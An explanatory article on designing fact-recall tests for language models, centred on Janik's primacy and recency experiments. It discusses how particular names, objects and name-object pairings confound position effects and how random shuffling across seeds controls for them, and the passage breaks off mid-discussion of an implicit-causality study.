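# Controlling for Names and Objects in Fact-Recall Tests of Language Models

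## How a fact-recall test works

A fact-recall test gives a language model a list of short invented facts and checks whether the model can supply one of them. The list might begin "Paul has a guitar. Ann has a bike." and continue for twenty people. The test ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Paul has a", and the model's next word is its answer. Researchers use these tests to measure how well a model keeps track of facts from earlier in a text, and whether a fact's place in the text makes a difference. The facts are invented so that the model can't have learned them in training. A correct answer must therefore come from the prompt (the text the model receives as input) or from a guess. Retrieving a fact from the prompt is called in-context recall. It differs from completing "The capital of France is", which relies on a fact the model learned in training.

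Language models handle text in tokens, pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next:

P(token | preceding text)

To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A fact-recall test can skip the writing and run the model just once, on the text up to the gap, to get the probabilities there. "Memory" here refers only to the model's behaviour. The word is slightly loose, because the model has no separate store for facts and the whole list is still part of its input when it computes the answer.

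### Janik's test, step by step

Psychologists have given people lists to memorise for more than a century. People tend to recall the first items (primacy) and the last items (recency) better than those in between, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped. Romuald Janik (2023) built a version of this experiment for GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with about 6 billion parameters, in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*. GPT-J is now old enough that its scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the test's design is unusually explicit, which makes it a good case for studying the controls.

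Each prompt has three parts. The first is a list of facts, all of one kind: "has a" (Paul has a guitar), "is a" (Paul is a physicist) or "lives in" (Paul lives in Dublin). The second is an intervening text that tells the reader to concentrate, "drink a cup of coffee, go for a walk" and complete the sentence that follows. The prompt ends with the query, such as "Paul lives in".

GPT-J then assigns a probability to every token that could fill the gap. Janik throws out all tokens that are not nouns, counting proper names and numbers as nouns, and looks at the one that ranks highest among the rest. If the list placed Paul in Dublin, the answer is correct when

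P(Dublin | preceding text) > P(w | preceding text) for every other noun w

and wrong otherwise. The noun filter does real work here. After "Paul has a", a model may well put most of its probability on an adjective such as "new", which is perfectly good English and tells nobody whether the model has kept track of the guitar. The rule also looks only at rank. Dublin wins with a probability of 4% if no other noun has more, and loses with 40% if Madrid has 41%. Each query therefore yields a plain yes or no, and the margin disappears.

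Janik preferred to test a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token from a large body of text and cannot follow instructions. A chatbot could be told what the task is, as a human participant is, but a low score might then mean that it had misread the instructions. Chatbots also go through further training with human feedback, much of it undisclosed. Janik instead gave the base model an unfinished sentence to complete. The intervening text does contain something that reads like an instruction, but the scoring doesn't require the model to obey it, because the model predicts the next word of the unfinished sentence either way.

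The text between the list and the query affects recall a good deal. When Janik used repetitions of the phrase "Humpty Dumpty" as filler, recall started very low, peaked at around ten repetitions and then slowly declined. When he instead inserted new facts about the same people (such as "Paul is a physicist" after "Paul has a guitar"), accuracy fell sharply and the recency effect vanished. Because different filler can produce a different recall curve, each curve describes a model's performance on a particular kind of prompt.

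With the standard filler, GPT-J's accuracy followed a clear U-shaped curve across positions in lists of 20 facts. This held for all three relations, although "lives in" facts were easier overall. As the lists grew longer, accuracy hardly changed on the first two or three facts and was nearly as stable on the last one or two.

The results of the replication on Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, were more mixed. Every size showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no recency. An earlier release of the same family, with a slightly different training regimen, had shown recency much more regularly, so Janik called recency the more brittle of the two effects. He also changed the scoring between the experiments. Pythia's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits some of the answer words ("trumpet" becomes "trump"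 and "et"), so he checked only the first piece, and he dropped the noun filter. A gap between GPT-J and a Pythia model may therefore come partly from the change in scoring. Comparisons among the Pythia sizes are safer because he used the same procedure for all of them.

### How a word can pass for a position

All of these findings are about list position, and every position has some word in it. The words can therefore introduce a confound, which is a property of the test material that varies with the thing under study and can produce the same result.

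Suppose a model recalls "guitar" 90% of the time and every other object 60% of the time, regardless of their positions in the list. If the test always puts the guitar first and shuffles the rest, accuracy will be 90% for the first position and 60% for the others, which looks like primacy. If the guitar always comes last, the same model will appear to show recency. More generally, if position i contributes a(i) to the score and word w contributes b(w), a test that always puts w at position i measures only the sum a(i) + b(w), so repeating the test cannot separate the two effects.

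A completely fixed list is even worse. The same prompt gives the same probabilities each time, so each position would yield a single yes or no, which is too little to compute a meaningful percentage. Janik addressed both problems by randomly shuffling names and answer words over many lists, so no word was tied to a particular position. His U-shaped curve is credible evidence about the effect of position only because he did this.

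### Later accounts of the curve

Janik thought the U-shaped recall curve came mostly from the training text. He suggested that people write in ways that suit human memory, and that the model learns this pattern. He gave two arguments against the rival view that the architecture produces the curve. First, the smallest Pythia model encodes position in the same way as the larger ones but shows no recency effect. Second, recall at first improves as filler moves the list further from the query, whereas a built-in preference for nearby tokens would make it worse. Both arguments concern recency and have little bearing on primacy.

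Later experiments suggest that this gap matters. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch on lists of 64 items, so that they could control what the models were trained to do. One task asked for the whole list in any order, and models trained on it showed primacy, tending to start from the beginning. Another asked only for the last few items and produced recency. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on the combined tasks developed the U-shaped curve, which supports the idea that training shapes the curve. But the whole-list task produced primacy only in models that process text from left to right. T5, which reads in both directions, had a flat curve on the same task.

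In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) attributes much more of the effect to architecture. Chowdhury calculates how strongly each input position influences the final token in a network with random weights, and finds a U-shaped curve before any training. In a left-to-right model, early tokens can reach the end by many more routes through the layers, while the last token has its own direct connection. The U persists after training, but Chowdhury expressly declines to equate influence with accuracy. The smallest Pythia model is also hard to explain if recency comes purely from architecture. Most likely, architecture creates a bias, especially towards the start, and training determines how much of it remains in the answers.

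Other work examines what the model does when it looks up a fact. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) ran models on pairs of prompts and copied the internal state at the last token from one run into the other. In the receiving prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the other prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the copied state carries Ann's position, second, the model should answer "jam" in the receiving run. If it carries the name Ann, the model should answer "ale". If it carries a pointer to the answer word, the model should answer "pie".

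With 20 such clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer at the two ends of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms made up for much of the loss. This pattern held across nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. If retrieval relies on the words themselves in the middle of the list, differences between easy and hard words might well be largest there, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test this.

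Not every task produces a U-shaped curve. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which tests question answering over retrieved material that includes images, accuracy fell from 45.2% when the relevant item came first to 32.3% in the middle and 28.6% at the end. Position effects also persist in text. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) still aims to flatten the curve for models of up to 32 billion parameters that answer questions from 10 to 30 documents.

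### When every answer is right

On short lists of simple facts, the curve often seems to disappear. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ten memory tasks from psychology. One task used statements such as "Alice lives in New York", and later statements updated some of them. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten tasks. In the digit task, they repeated sequences of twenty digits without error, while people managed 6.88 on average.

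Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested directly for a position effect and found none. GPT-4.1 was right about the studied words at every position of 12-word lists. But they tested recognition, in which the model saw a word and had to say whether it had been on the list. This is easier than producing the word, and in people too the recognition curve is flatter than the recall curve. Position was also confounded with word type, because the lists ran from the strongest associates of a theme word to weaker ones. Since the model scored perfectly at every position, the results could not show an effect of either.

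This is a ceiling effect, in which a test is so easy that real differences barely show in the scores. Suppose an easy word triples the odds of a correct answer. A model that is right half the time on ordinary words will be right 75% of the time on the easy one, a gain of 25 points. A model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary words will rise to about 99.7%, a gain of less than one point, even though the advantage in odds is the same. The effect of a favourable position can be hidden in the same way, so a flat line near 100% is poor evidence that a model treats all words or all positions alike.

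There is direct evidence that a fact's position can have a marked effect on a model even when its scores are near-perfect. In the combined training of Salvatore and colleagues, a Llama model recalled its lists almost flawlessly, yet it had begun to start its answers from either end of the list, much as the smaller models did. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) tested models on lists of four facts, and they answered correctly at least 97.5% of the time. Zhou then calculated the average change in a model's internal state when the question switches from the fact at one position to the fact at a target position, and added that change to the state for a new list. If the edit works, the model answers with the fact at the target position even though the question hasn't changed. In the Qwen model, over lists of up to eight facts, edits aimed at the first fact succeeded 82 to 95%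 of the time. Success fell towards the middle and in most lists rose slightly at the end. A failed edit is not a recall error, so these results do not prove that the model would make more errors in the middle of a list on a harder test.

A designer who wants to see such differences can make the test harder, with longer lists or interfering facts, or can measure how strongly the model favors each answer. Cao and colleagues did both in a second experiment. They paired each invented object with one to twenty locations and recorded the odds GPT-4.1 gave to "old" against "new". The model accepted 97.0% of true pairs when objects had the fewest locations and 98.8% when they had the most. Over the same range, its wrong acceptances of false pairs made from familiar objects and locations rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. A test with only true pairs would therefore have found no interference.

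## How particular names and objects change recall scores

Each fact in a list contains two words that can affect the score, a name and an answer. They can matter separately or as a pair, so the score for the fact at position i is roughly

a(i) + n(name) + b(answer) + c(name, answer)

Here a(i) is again the effect of the position, n and b are the effects of the name and the answer word, and c is the extra effect of this particular pair. How badly a fixed list distorts the curve depends on the size of n, b and c. In published experiments, the effect of changing the words ranges from almost nothing to most of the score.

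### Names with a famous bearer

Language models can associate a first name with a particular person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave first names to the language models of the day and looked at the most likely next word. GPT2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8% after "Donald" on its own. The probability was 99.0% in a sentence that began like a CNN news report, and still 34.1% when the speaker was introducing a best friend called Donald. For more ordinary names, the prediction depended on the setting. "Mueller" followed "Robert" with a probability of 82.2% in the news sentence, but "Robert" on its own was not linked to anyone in particular.

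A surname doesn't fit after "Donald has a", so this error won't appear directly in a fact-recall test, but the association can still affect what comes next. Shwartz and colleagues had each model write 50 endings to sentences such as "Donald is a", which is also the form of Janik's occupation query. They then removed the name and trained a classifier to tell which of two people an ending described. For GPT2-XL, the classifier's average F1 (where 1 is perfect) was 0.97 for Bernie and 0.92 for Donald, compared with a mean of 0.55 over all names. GPT2-XL therefore strongly associated the name Donald with particular content before any list supplied a fact about him.

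In a fixed list, the resulting error can raise or lower the score for a position. If Donald always comes seventh and is always a politician, the score for the seventh position includes correct answers that the model could have given without the list. If he is always a baker, the model's strong association of the name with politicians competes with the stated fact, and recall at the seventh position looks worse than it is.

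Which names skew recall scores depends on the model's training text. Given only a first name, GPT2-XL produced the expected surname for 50.7% of people prominent in the news. The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for none of them. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, did better on historical figures (35.9%) than on people in the news (14.1%). It would therefore be hard to make a list of safe names that works for every model.

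Avoiding politicians' names helps, but probably not enough. Shwartz and colleagues also wrote 26 question templates with two people in each, and counted how often swapping the two names changed the outcome. For models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, this happened in 7.3 to 15.7% of cases. Janik used neither Donald nor Hillary, but his twenty names include Mark, Mary and Christine, each of which was among the five names most likely to change the outcome for at least one model. Swaps involving Mark changed the outcome for RoBERTa-base in 25.6% of cases. For models trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles in which names are interchangeable, swaps changed the outcome in at most 2.5% of cases. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that training on so many generic uses of names had weakened the names' associations.

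### Common nouns

Janik's highest-ranked-noun rule favours nouns that often follow "has a" in any text. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 2% and "trumpet" 0.05% after a bare "has a". It is then given a list in which Paul has a trumpet and Ann has a dog, and after "Paul has a" it gives "dog" 10% and "trumpet" 4%. The list has made "trumpet" 80 times as likely and "dog" only five times as likely, so the model has clearly used some information about Paul, but the rule still marks the answer wrong because "dog" ranks higher.

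In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), the proposed remedy is to divide by the probability that the word would have had anyway:

P(w | whole prompt) / P(w | "has a")

On this measure, "trumpet" scores 80 and "dog" scores 5. But the ratio measures how much the prompt raised a word's probability, while Janik's rule is based on which noun the model would rank first. The ratio can also be large when the probability of a very unlikely word rises only slightly.

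The plain ranking favors common nouns because they need less support from the list to rank first, and because the model defaults to them when it fails to recall the right object. If "dog" is always at position 12, some of the correct answers there are lucky guesses, and the same guess is wrong at every other position. Nouns from outside the list also compete, since "Paul has a problem" is ordinary English. Word preferences can be strong in recent models too. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) measured a swing of 1.58 nats, or odds of nearly five to one, from word preference alone when the test did not balance the words.

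### Pairs that sound right

Sometimes the combination of a name and an occupation affects recall even though neither word is unusual. Janik's occupations include nurse and soldier. If a model associates nursing with women, it can easily get "Mary is a nurse" right without the list, while "Mary is a soldier" goes against its expectation. If one version of a fixed list opens with "Mary is a nurse" and another has "Mark is a nurse" halfway down, the results would then show an advantage for the start of the list that is actually caused by the pairing. This effect is the term c in the sum, and a designer can't find it by checking names and occupations separately.

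A name can prompt a wrong answer that isn't among the cities being tested. Janik's names include Pierre and Ivan, but none of his twenty cities is in France or Russia. A model can still predict "Paris" after "Pierre lives in".

*LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (Machlab and Battle, 2024) shows how strong such a rival can be. It used a needle test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long filler text and then asks the model about it. Machlab and Battle took the filler from Paul Graham's essays and varied its length and the needle's position. One needle stated that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Another made the same claim about an invented town, Thornfield Hollow, and an invented nature preserve. The third stated that a company called PistachioAI had received a patent before its Series A, an early round of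 investment.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on PistachioAI, 93.7% on Thornfield Hollow and 68.2% on San Francisco. The errors unique to San Francisco were answers from the model's own knowledge, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge or Alcatraz, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the information provided.

These percentages come from a grader that gave each answer 1 to 5 points, so a model that failed every time would still score 20%. If every answer had earned either 1 or 5, a score of 68.2% would mean that only about 60% were right. The differences between the three needles also can't be attributed to names alone, because whole sentences changed. The needles about PistachioAI and Thornfield Hollow, both invented names, scored six percentage points apart, but they also differ in length, topic and question, any of which could explain the gap.

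Comparing San Francisco with Thornfield Hollow is better because only the places in the sentence differ. GPT-4 Turbo seems to be an exception in this comparison. Of the other eight models, five did as well or slightly better with San Francisco, and no gap reached five points. But GPT-4 Turbo's failures increased in texts of more than 32,000 tokens, and none of the other models could take in much more than that. So the test doesn't show that they would have avoided the same failures in a longer text.

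### Spelling and tokens

Scoring only the first piece of a split word, as Janik did with Pythia, can overstate a model's recall. "Porsche" was split into "P" and "orsche", so a wrong answer that also began with a separate "P" would be marked correct. In a fixed list, these errors would always inflate the score for the same position, the one that holds "Porsche".

A name may also cause errors when the tokenizer splits it into pieces that resemble other words. *What's in a Name?* (2020) examined BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers trained further for particular tasks. Its tokenizer split "Tobey" into "To" and "bey", and "Injuin" into "In" and "juin". When correcting grammar, the model deleted "Injuin" from a sentence, perhaps because the first piece looked like a stray preposition. In a recall test, such an error would lower the score wherever that name appeared.

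Such accidents seem to be rare. In the same grammar task, accuracy did not differ significantly between names of one token, two tokens, and three or more. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found a similar result when it asked current models to choose between pairs of words. The models showed no preference for short or long human names, although they preferred shorter names for fictional cities. They also preferred baby names popular in recent decades to those popular in 1960, which won fewer than 42% of their comparisons. These are preferences rather than recall errors, but they give test designers more reason to worry about mixing names from different generations than about mixing short and long names.

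### Early renaming experiments

*What's in a Name?* measures the effect of names by changing them and leaving the rest of the text alone. Its main experiment ran each test sentence through BERT with 50 different replacement names and recorded the best and worst results. In paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, F1 was 84.8 out of 100 with the original company names, 90.0 with the best replacements and 79.9 with the worst. Results varied far more in coreference resolution, where the model identifies which expressions refer to the same person. F1 ranged from 60.9 to 87.9, and predictions stayed the same across all 50 names for only 12.9% of test documents.

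The last figure sounds worse than it is, because 50 attempts give a model many chances to slip. Suppose each replacement has a 4% chance of changing something in a document, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 leave it unchanged is then

0.96^50 ≈ 0.13

which is almost exactly the observed stability. A typical new name may therefore do little harm even if most documents have some name that would. A fixed list is a single draw from this lottery, and nobody knows in advance whether it is a good one.

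BERT's question-answering score on SQuAD hardly changed, falling from 82.0 to 81.9. The experiment tried only 10 replacements on this task, so it was less likely to find a damaging one. The result still matters for fact-recall tests. Each SQuAD answer is a span of the passage given to the model, so this task is the closest of the four to in-context recall.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, measured average scores rather than the extremes examined in the earlier study. When the answer was a person, organisation or place, they renamed it throughout the passage and question. They tested three models on five question sets, averaging the scores over five random sets of replacement names. The table gives BERT's percentage of exactly correct answers on three of the question sets.

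| Question set | Original names | Names shuffled within the test set | Real names from databases | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

New names lowered scores by two or three points on SQuAD and by about 20 on SearchQA and TriviaQA. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. People marked the answers in SQuAD's passages, while for the other two sets an automatic procedure matched questions to web passages that contained the answer, whether or not the passage gave any evidence for it. A model trained on such data can do well by learning that Jack Higgins is a British author and picking his name whenever the answer should be a British author.

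Shuffling the names brought no new words into the test, but TriviaQA scores still fell by 14 points, so unfamiliar spelling can't be the whole explanation. Replacing place names lowered scores more than replacing people's names. On TriviaQA, scores fell by 19.0 points with new people's names and 36.3 with new place names. On Natural Questions, a set built from real search queries, they fell by 1.3 and 5.0. If this carries over to lists of facts, the choice of words could affect recall of "lives in" more than the other relations, even though Janik's model scored highest on it.

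### Facts learned in training

The largest recent effects come from tasks in which the prompt doesn't contain the answer and the model must recall it from the name alone. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikidata, a public database. Its dataset, RedirectQA, has 15,888 pairs of questions, and each pair tests the same fact using two names for the same thing. For example, Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered that he is an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

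In a pilot on another dataset, 23.7% of such pairs produced one right and one wrong answer. In RedirectQA, small spelling differences did the least harm across the 13 models. Aliases and abbreviations did more, and initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult. Sometimes the less official name worked better, so using the standard name doesn't guarantee an easy question.

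Frequency explains surprisingly little of these differences. Accuracy was higher for names that were more common in the training text. But once Nishida and colleagues controlled for how often the text mentioned the person or thing under any name, the correlation between accuracy and the frequency of the particular name was only 0.07 for Pythia-12B. *What's in a Name?* had also found no strong link between accuracy and how often a company appeared in the data used to train BERT for the task. Accuracy was higher for Goldman, which appeared in four sentence pairs, than for Microsoft, which appeared in more than 30. Matching a word pool on frequency will therefore remove only part of the difference between words.

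Replacing real names can sharply lower a model's scores on the parts of a task that require facts about the named things, with much less effect on the rest. In *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026), models had to find and repair damaged entries in a table of hospitals. When meaningless syllables replaced the hospitals' names, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 for repairing names and other identifying entries fell from 0.88 to 0.16. Two other models' scores fell by at least 0.59. DeepSeek could still detect many of the errors, with an F1 of 0.73, and its F1 for repairing the other columns stayed between 0.91 and 0.95. The syllables removed its access to facts about real hospitals but hardly hurt its general handling of the table.

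Real names can also mislead models. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names and other identifying details with numbered labels, so every mention of London became the same location label. They tested five models on eleven benchmarks. Scores mostly fell, but they mostly rose on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B's score on that benchmark rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the original names had triggered false associations.

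In contrast to these results, *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) tested nine models on 1,742 facts in five languages and found that names made almost no difference. In a typical prompt, somebody travels to a country on business, and the model must say which official language this person should use on the paperwork. The traveller had either an invented name, absent from several large collections of text, or one of 50 common names for each language. Real names did not systematically raise or lower scores. When the prompts were in English, the average scores for English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese names were typically within about one percentage point of each other.

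This doesn't contradict RedirectQA, because Liu and colleagues changed the name of a traveller who only connects the two sentences and has nothing to do with the answer, while Nishida and colleagues changed the name of the thing the question was about. Liu and colleagues' figures also pool many names, so the effects of an easy name and a hard one of the same origin could cancel out. Their study is good evidence against a general penalty for foreign or invented names, but weaker evidence on whether a particular name is harmless.

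### Inference about people and events

When the model has to work something out, renaming usually lowers scores less than in the hospital table, but often by more than one point. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, asked models what characters in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace* really meant by their polite remarks. In October 2026 they reported a renaming test on 508 multiple-choice questions. They made two versions that replaced all the characters' names but kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships.

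Four models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points on average. Qwen3.8-Max lost the most, falling from 67.9 to 58.2%. Its scores under the two sets of new names were only 0.2 points apart, so the loss came from removing the original names, not from an unlucky choice of replacements. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 3.54 points on average, but its scores under the two sets differed by 3.15 points, so the choice between two arbitrary sets of names mattered nearly as much as the change from familiar to unfamiliar names. A fifth model, which Kang and colleagues had trained on the same drama, gained 0.69 points.

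The names in a well-known drama may help a model recall the plot, or commentary that explains a scene, leaving it less to infer. On MUSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, Deußer and colleagues replaced names with labels that still distinguished the people. GPT-4o mini's score stayed at 0.70, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. When Deußer and colleagues used the same marker for everyone, GPT-4o mini's score fell to 0.52 because the model could no longer tell the people apart.

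### Facts stated in the prompt

For in-context recall, the reported effects are smaller and less consistent. The most useful recent comparison is *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, making all the people, places, numbers and dates fictitious but keeping the structure the same. Nine models answered questions about both versions. Some questions required reasoning, while the answers to others were stated in the text.

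All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Scores also fell on questions about stated facts, whereas SQuAD scores were unaffected in the BERT study. OLMo-3 7B Think, a small open model, lost 9.3 points on stated-fact questions and 8.1 on reasoning questions. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on each.

The same two models lost less on stated facts when the answer stayed the same and everything around it was still fictitious. Their losses were 1.6 and 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison is imperfect because these were different questions, but it suggests that the answer word matters more than the names around it, or that b is larger than n in the sum above.

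Scores can fall much further when a substitution removes meaning along with the name. On RGB, a benchmark in which models answer from supplied passages, the labels used by Deußer and colleagues lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.32. These labels carry far less information than names. In one of their examples from another benchmark, the labels replaced the Earth and the Sun in a question about eclipses, and in another example they hid the exchange rates that the model had to compare. Changing "Paul" to "Peter" removes no such information, so the RGB result is a poor guide to how shuffling a list of names would affect scores.

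Scores on lists of invented facts should therefore depend less on word choice than scores on most of the tasks above, because what the model knows about a familiar name doesn't help and it has nothing to infer. Common nouns, expected pairs and the occasional famous namesake can still compete with the correct answer. This competition should matter most when the model is unsure, because a small preference can then decide which noun it ranks first.

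The small average effects are only partly reassuring, though. Yan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues pooled many names, but a fixed list of twenty facts has only one name and one object at each position. Its recall curve therefore depends on how much individual words differ, and two words can differ by ten points even if the pool's average stays the same.

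## Randomly permuting names and objects across seeds

Random permutation controls for these differences without measuring whether, for example, "guitar" is easier than "trumpet" or GPT-J has trouble with Ivan. Janik shuffled the names and objects so often that each word's advantage or handicap affected every position about equally.

### The procedure

Janik started with a pool of 20 first names and, for each relation, a pool of 20 answer words. The test for a list of k facts runs as follows:

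1. Shuffle the 20 names so that every order is equally likely.
2. Shuffle the 20 answer words in the same way, independently of the names.
3. Pair the first name with the first answer word, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Write the first k pairs as facts and discard the rest.
5. For each of the k positions, add the intervening text and the query about that fact, run the model, and record 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.
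6. Go back to step 1 and shuffle again.

Accuracy at a position is the fraction of lists with a correct answer at that position. Janik's basic procedure used 30 lists. To plot accuracy against position, he ran it with five random seeds, which gave 150 lists and so 150 yes-or-no answers per position. For lists of 20 facts, that makes 3,000 queries.

The usual way to make every order equally likely is the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which works backwards through the list and swaps each word with one picked at random from itself and the words before it. Picking from the whole list at each step instead makes some orders more likely than others. With three words, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of swaps, which can't be divided evenly among the six possible orders. Standard library functions avoid this mistake, so it is mostly a risk for people who write their own shuffle.

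Here is a pool of four names and four objects before shuffling and after two rounds of it:

| Position | Unshuffled | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul has a guitar | Ann has a boat | Mary has a guitar |
| 2 | Ann has a bike | Ivan has a guitar | Paul has a bike |
| 3 | Mary has a cat | Paul has a cat | Ivan has a boat |
| 4 | Ivan has a boat | Mary has a bike | Ann has a cat |

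Ivan has the boat both before shuffling and in the second list. This is normal, because two random pairings of the same words share one pair on average, however long the lists are. If a designer threw out such repeats, the possible orders would no longer all be equally likely.

If k were 3, the bottom row would disappear, so the first list would lose Mary and the bike, and the second would lose Ann and the cat. The choice of words therefore varies from list to list whenever k is smaller than the pool. This variation matters when comparing list lengths. If a designer always built five-fact lists from the first five words of Janik's object pool (bike, cat, dog, guitar and piano) and used the cars and the boat only in longer lists, any difference between short and long lists could come from the cars rather than from length.

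### Shuffling only part of the list

Some simpler procedures also produce a different list every time but solve only part of the problem. The sum from the previous section, a(i) + n(name) + b(answer) + c(name, answer), shows which part remains. The table gives the expected score at position i under each procedure, for lists that use the whole pool.

| Procedure | Expected score at position i |
|---|---|
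| Fixed list | a(i) + n, b and c of the one fact at i |
| Shuffle the answer words only | a(i) + n of the name at i + average b + average c for that name |
| Shuffle the names only | a(i) + average n + b of the word at i + average c for that word |
| Reorder whole facts | a(i) + average n + average b + average c over the 20 pairs in use |
| Shuffle both independently | a(i) + average n + average b + average c over all 400 possible pairs |

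Shuffling only the objects used as answers is the most misleading of these procedures, because the changing pairings make every list look new while each name keeps its position. If Donald is seventh in the first list, he is seventh in all of them, so whatever the model associates with Donald affects the score for the seventh position however many times the test is repeated. Shuffling only the names causes the same problem with the objects.

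Reordering whole facts keeps Paul paired with his guitar but puts the pair at every position across seeds, so the effect of a particular word can't be mistaken for an effect of position. If position and pair effects add, the accuracy curve has the correct shape and only its height depends on which 20 pairs were chosen. Suppose a model always misses "Mary is a soldier" and recalls every other fact 80% of the time. Expected accuracy at every position is 76% if the fixed pairing includes that fact and 80% if it doesn't. If names and objects are shuffled independently, the pair appears at a given position in one of every 400 lists on average, and expected accuracy is 79.8%.

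The height of the curve matters when a researcher compares two relations or two models, as Janik did when he found "lives in" facts easier than the others. Fixed pairs can also distort the curve's shape if the effects of pairing and position don't simply add. For example, an odd pairing might reduce recall more in the middle of the list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models relied more on the words themselves. Re-pairing takes one more line of code, so there is little reason to leave it out.

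### How often each word reaches each position

Random permutation makes the expected scores fair, but the actual counts in 150 lists are uneven. Each list puts a given name at a given position with probability 1/20. Over 150 independent lists, the number of times this happens follows a binomial distribution with

mean = 150 × 1/20 = 7.5

standard deviation = √(150 × 1/20 × 19/20) ≈ 2.7

One position may therefore get Ivan four times and another eleven times. These counts don't depend on k, because shortening the list only removes the later positions.

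With 150 lists, a name rarely misses a position entirely. The chance that a given name never appears at a given position is 0.95^150, or about 1 in 2,000, and there are only 400 combinations of name and position. With 30 lists, the chance is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so roughly 86 of the 400 combinations would be missing. A curve from 30 lists is still unbiased, but the selection of names differs noticeably between positions.

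A given name-object pair appears at a given position much less often than a given name does. The probability is 1/400 per list, or 0.375 appearances on average in 150 lists. Only about 125 of the 400 possible pairs appear at that position at least once, so the lists randomly sample the pair effects instead of covering them all. This is good enough if no single pair dominates the results, and none can, because each appearance changes the accuracy at its position by at most 1/150, or 0.7 percentage points.

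### A name the model never recalls

An extreme example shows what the shuffling does to a bad word. Suppose a model never recalls the fact about one of the 20 names and recalls every other fact 80% of the time, regardless of position. With a fixed order of names, accuracy is 0% at the bad name's position and 80% everywhere else. With random permutation, the expected accuracy at every position is

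19/20 × 80% + 1/20 × 0% = 76%

Shuffling spreads the accuracy loss from the bad name evenly, so the expected curve is flat, as it should be. Average accuracy is still four points lower than it would be without that name, and more repetitions won't remove this loss.

The observed curve won't be perfectly flat, partly because the bad name reaches some positions more often than others. A position that gets it 3 times has an expected accuracy of 80% × 147/150 = 78.4%, and one that gets it 13 times has 73.1%. The standard deviation from this source is

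80% × 2.7/150 ≈ 1.4 percentage points

It would be a mistake to add these 1.4 points to the ordinary sampling error for 150 answers with a 76% chance of success, which is about 3.5 points. The 3.5 points already include them. If every position received the bad name equally often, the ordinary luck of the other answers would still leave about 3.2 points, and the two sources combine as squares:

3.2² + 1.4² ≈ 3.5²

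Exact balance would therefore remove only a small part of the error here, even though the bad name is the worst possible. It would help more if several names were this bad.

In lists of 20 facts, the uneven counts also partly offset each other. Every list contains the bad name exactly once, so if it appears too rarely at one position, it appears too often across the others. The expected average over the whole curve is therefore 76% however the shuffles turn out. In shorter lists, which may not include the name, this average can vary too.

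### Averaging over words in other experiments

Averaging over names predates Janik's study. *John praised Mary because he?* (Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard, 2021) studied implicit causality, the tendency of some verbs to suggest who caused an event. After "John praised Mary because", most people expect an explanation about Mary, but after "John apologised to Mary because", they expect one about John. The experiment compared the probabilities that language models gave to "he" and "she" across 305 verbs.

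A model's preference might come from the particular names, so Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used 10 male and 10 female names and made 200 versions of each sentence. The number matches every possible combination of one man and one woman in both orders (10 × 10 × 2), so they probably covered the combinations exhaustively and did not draw them at random. For each verb they counted the versions in which the model favoured the subject of the sentence (s) or the object (o), and calculated

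bias = 100 × (s − o)/(s + o)

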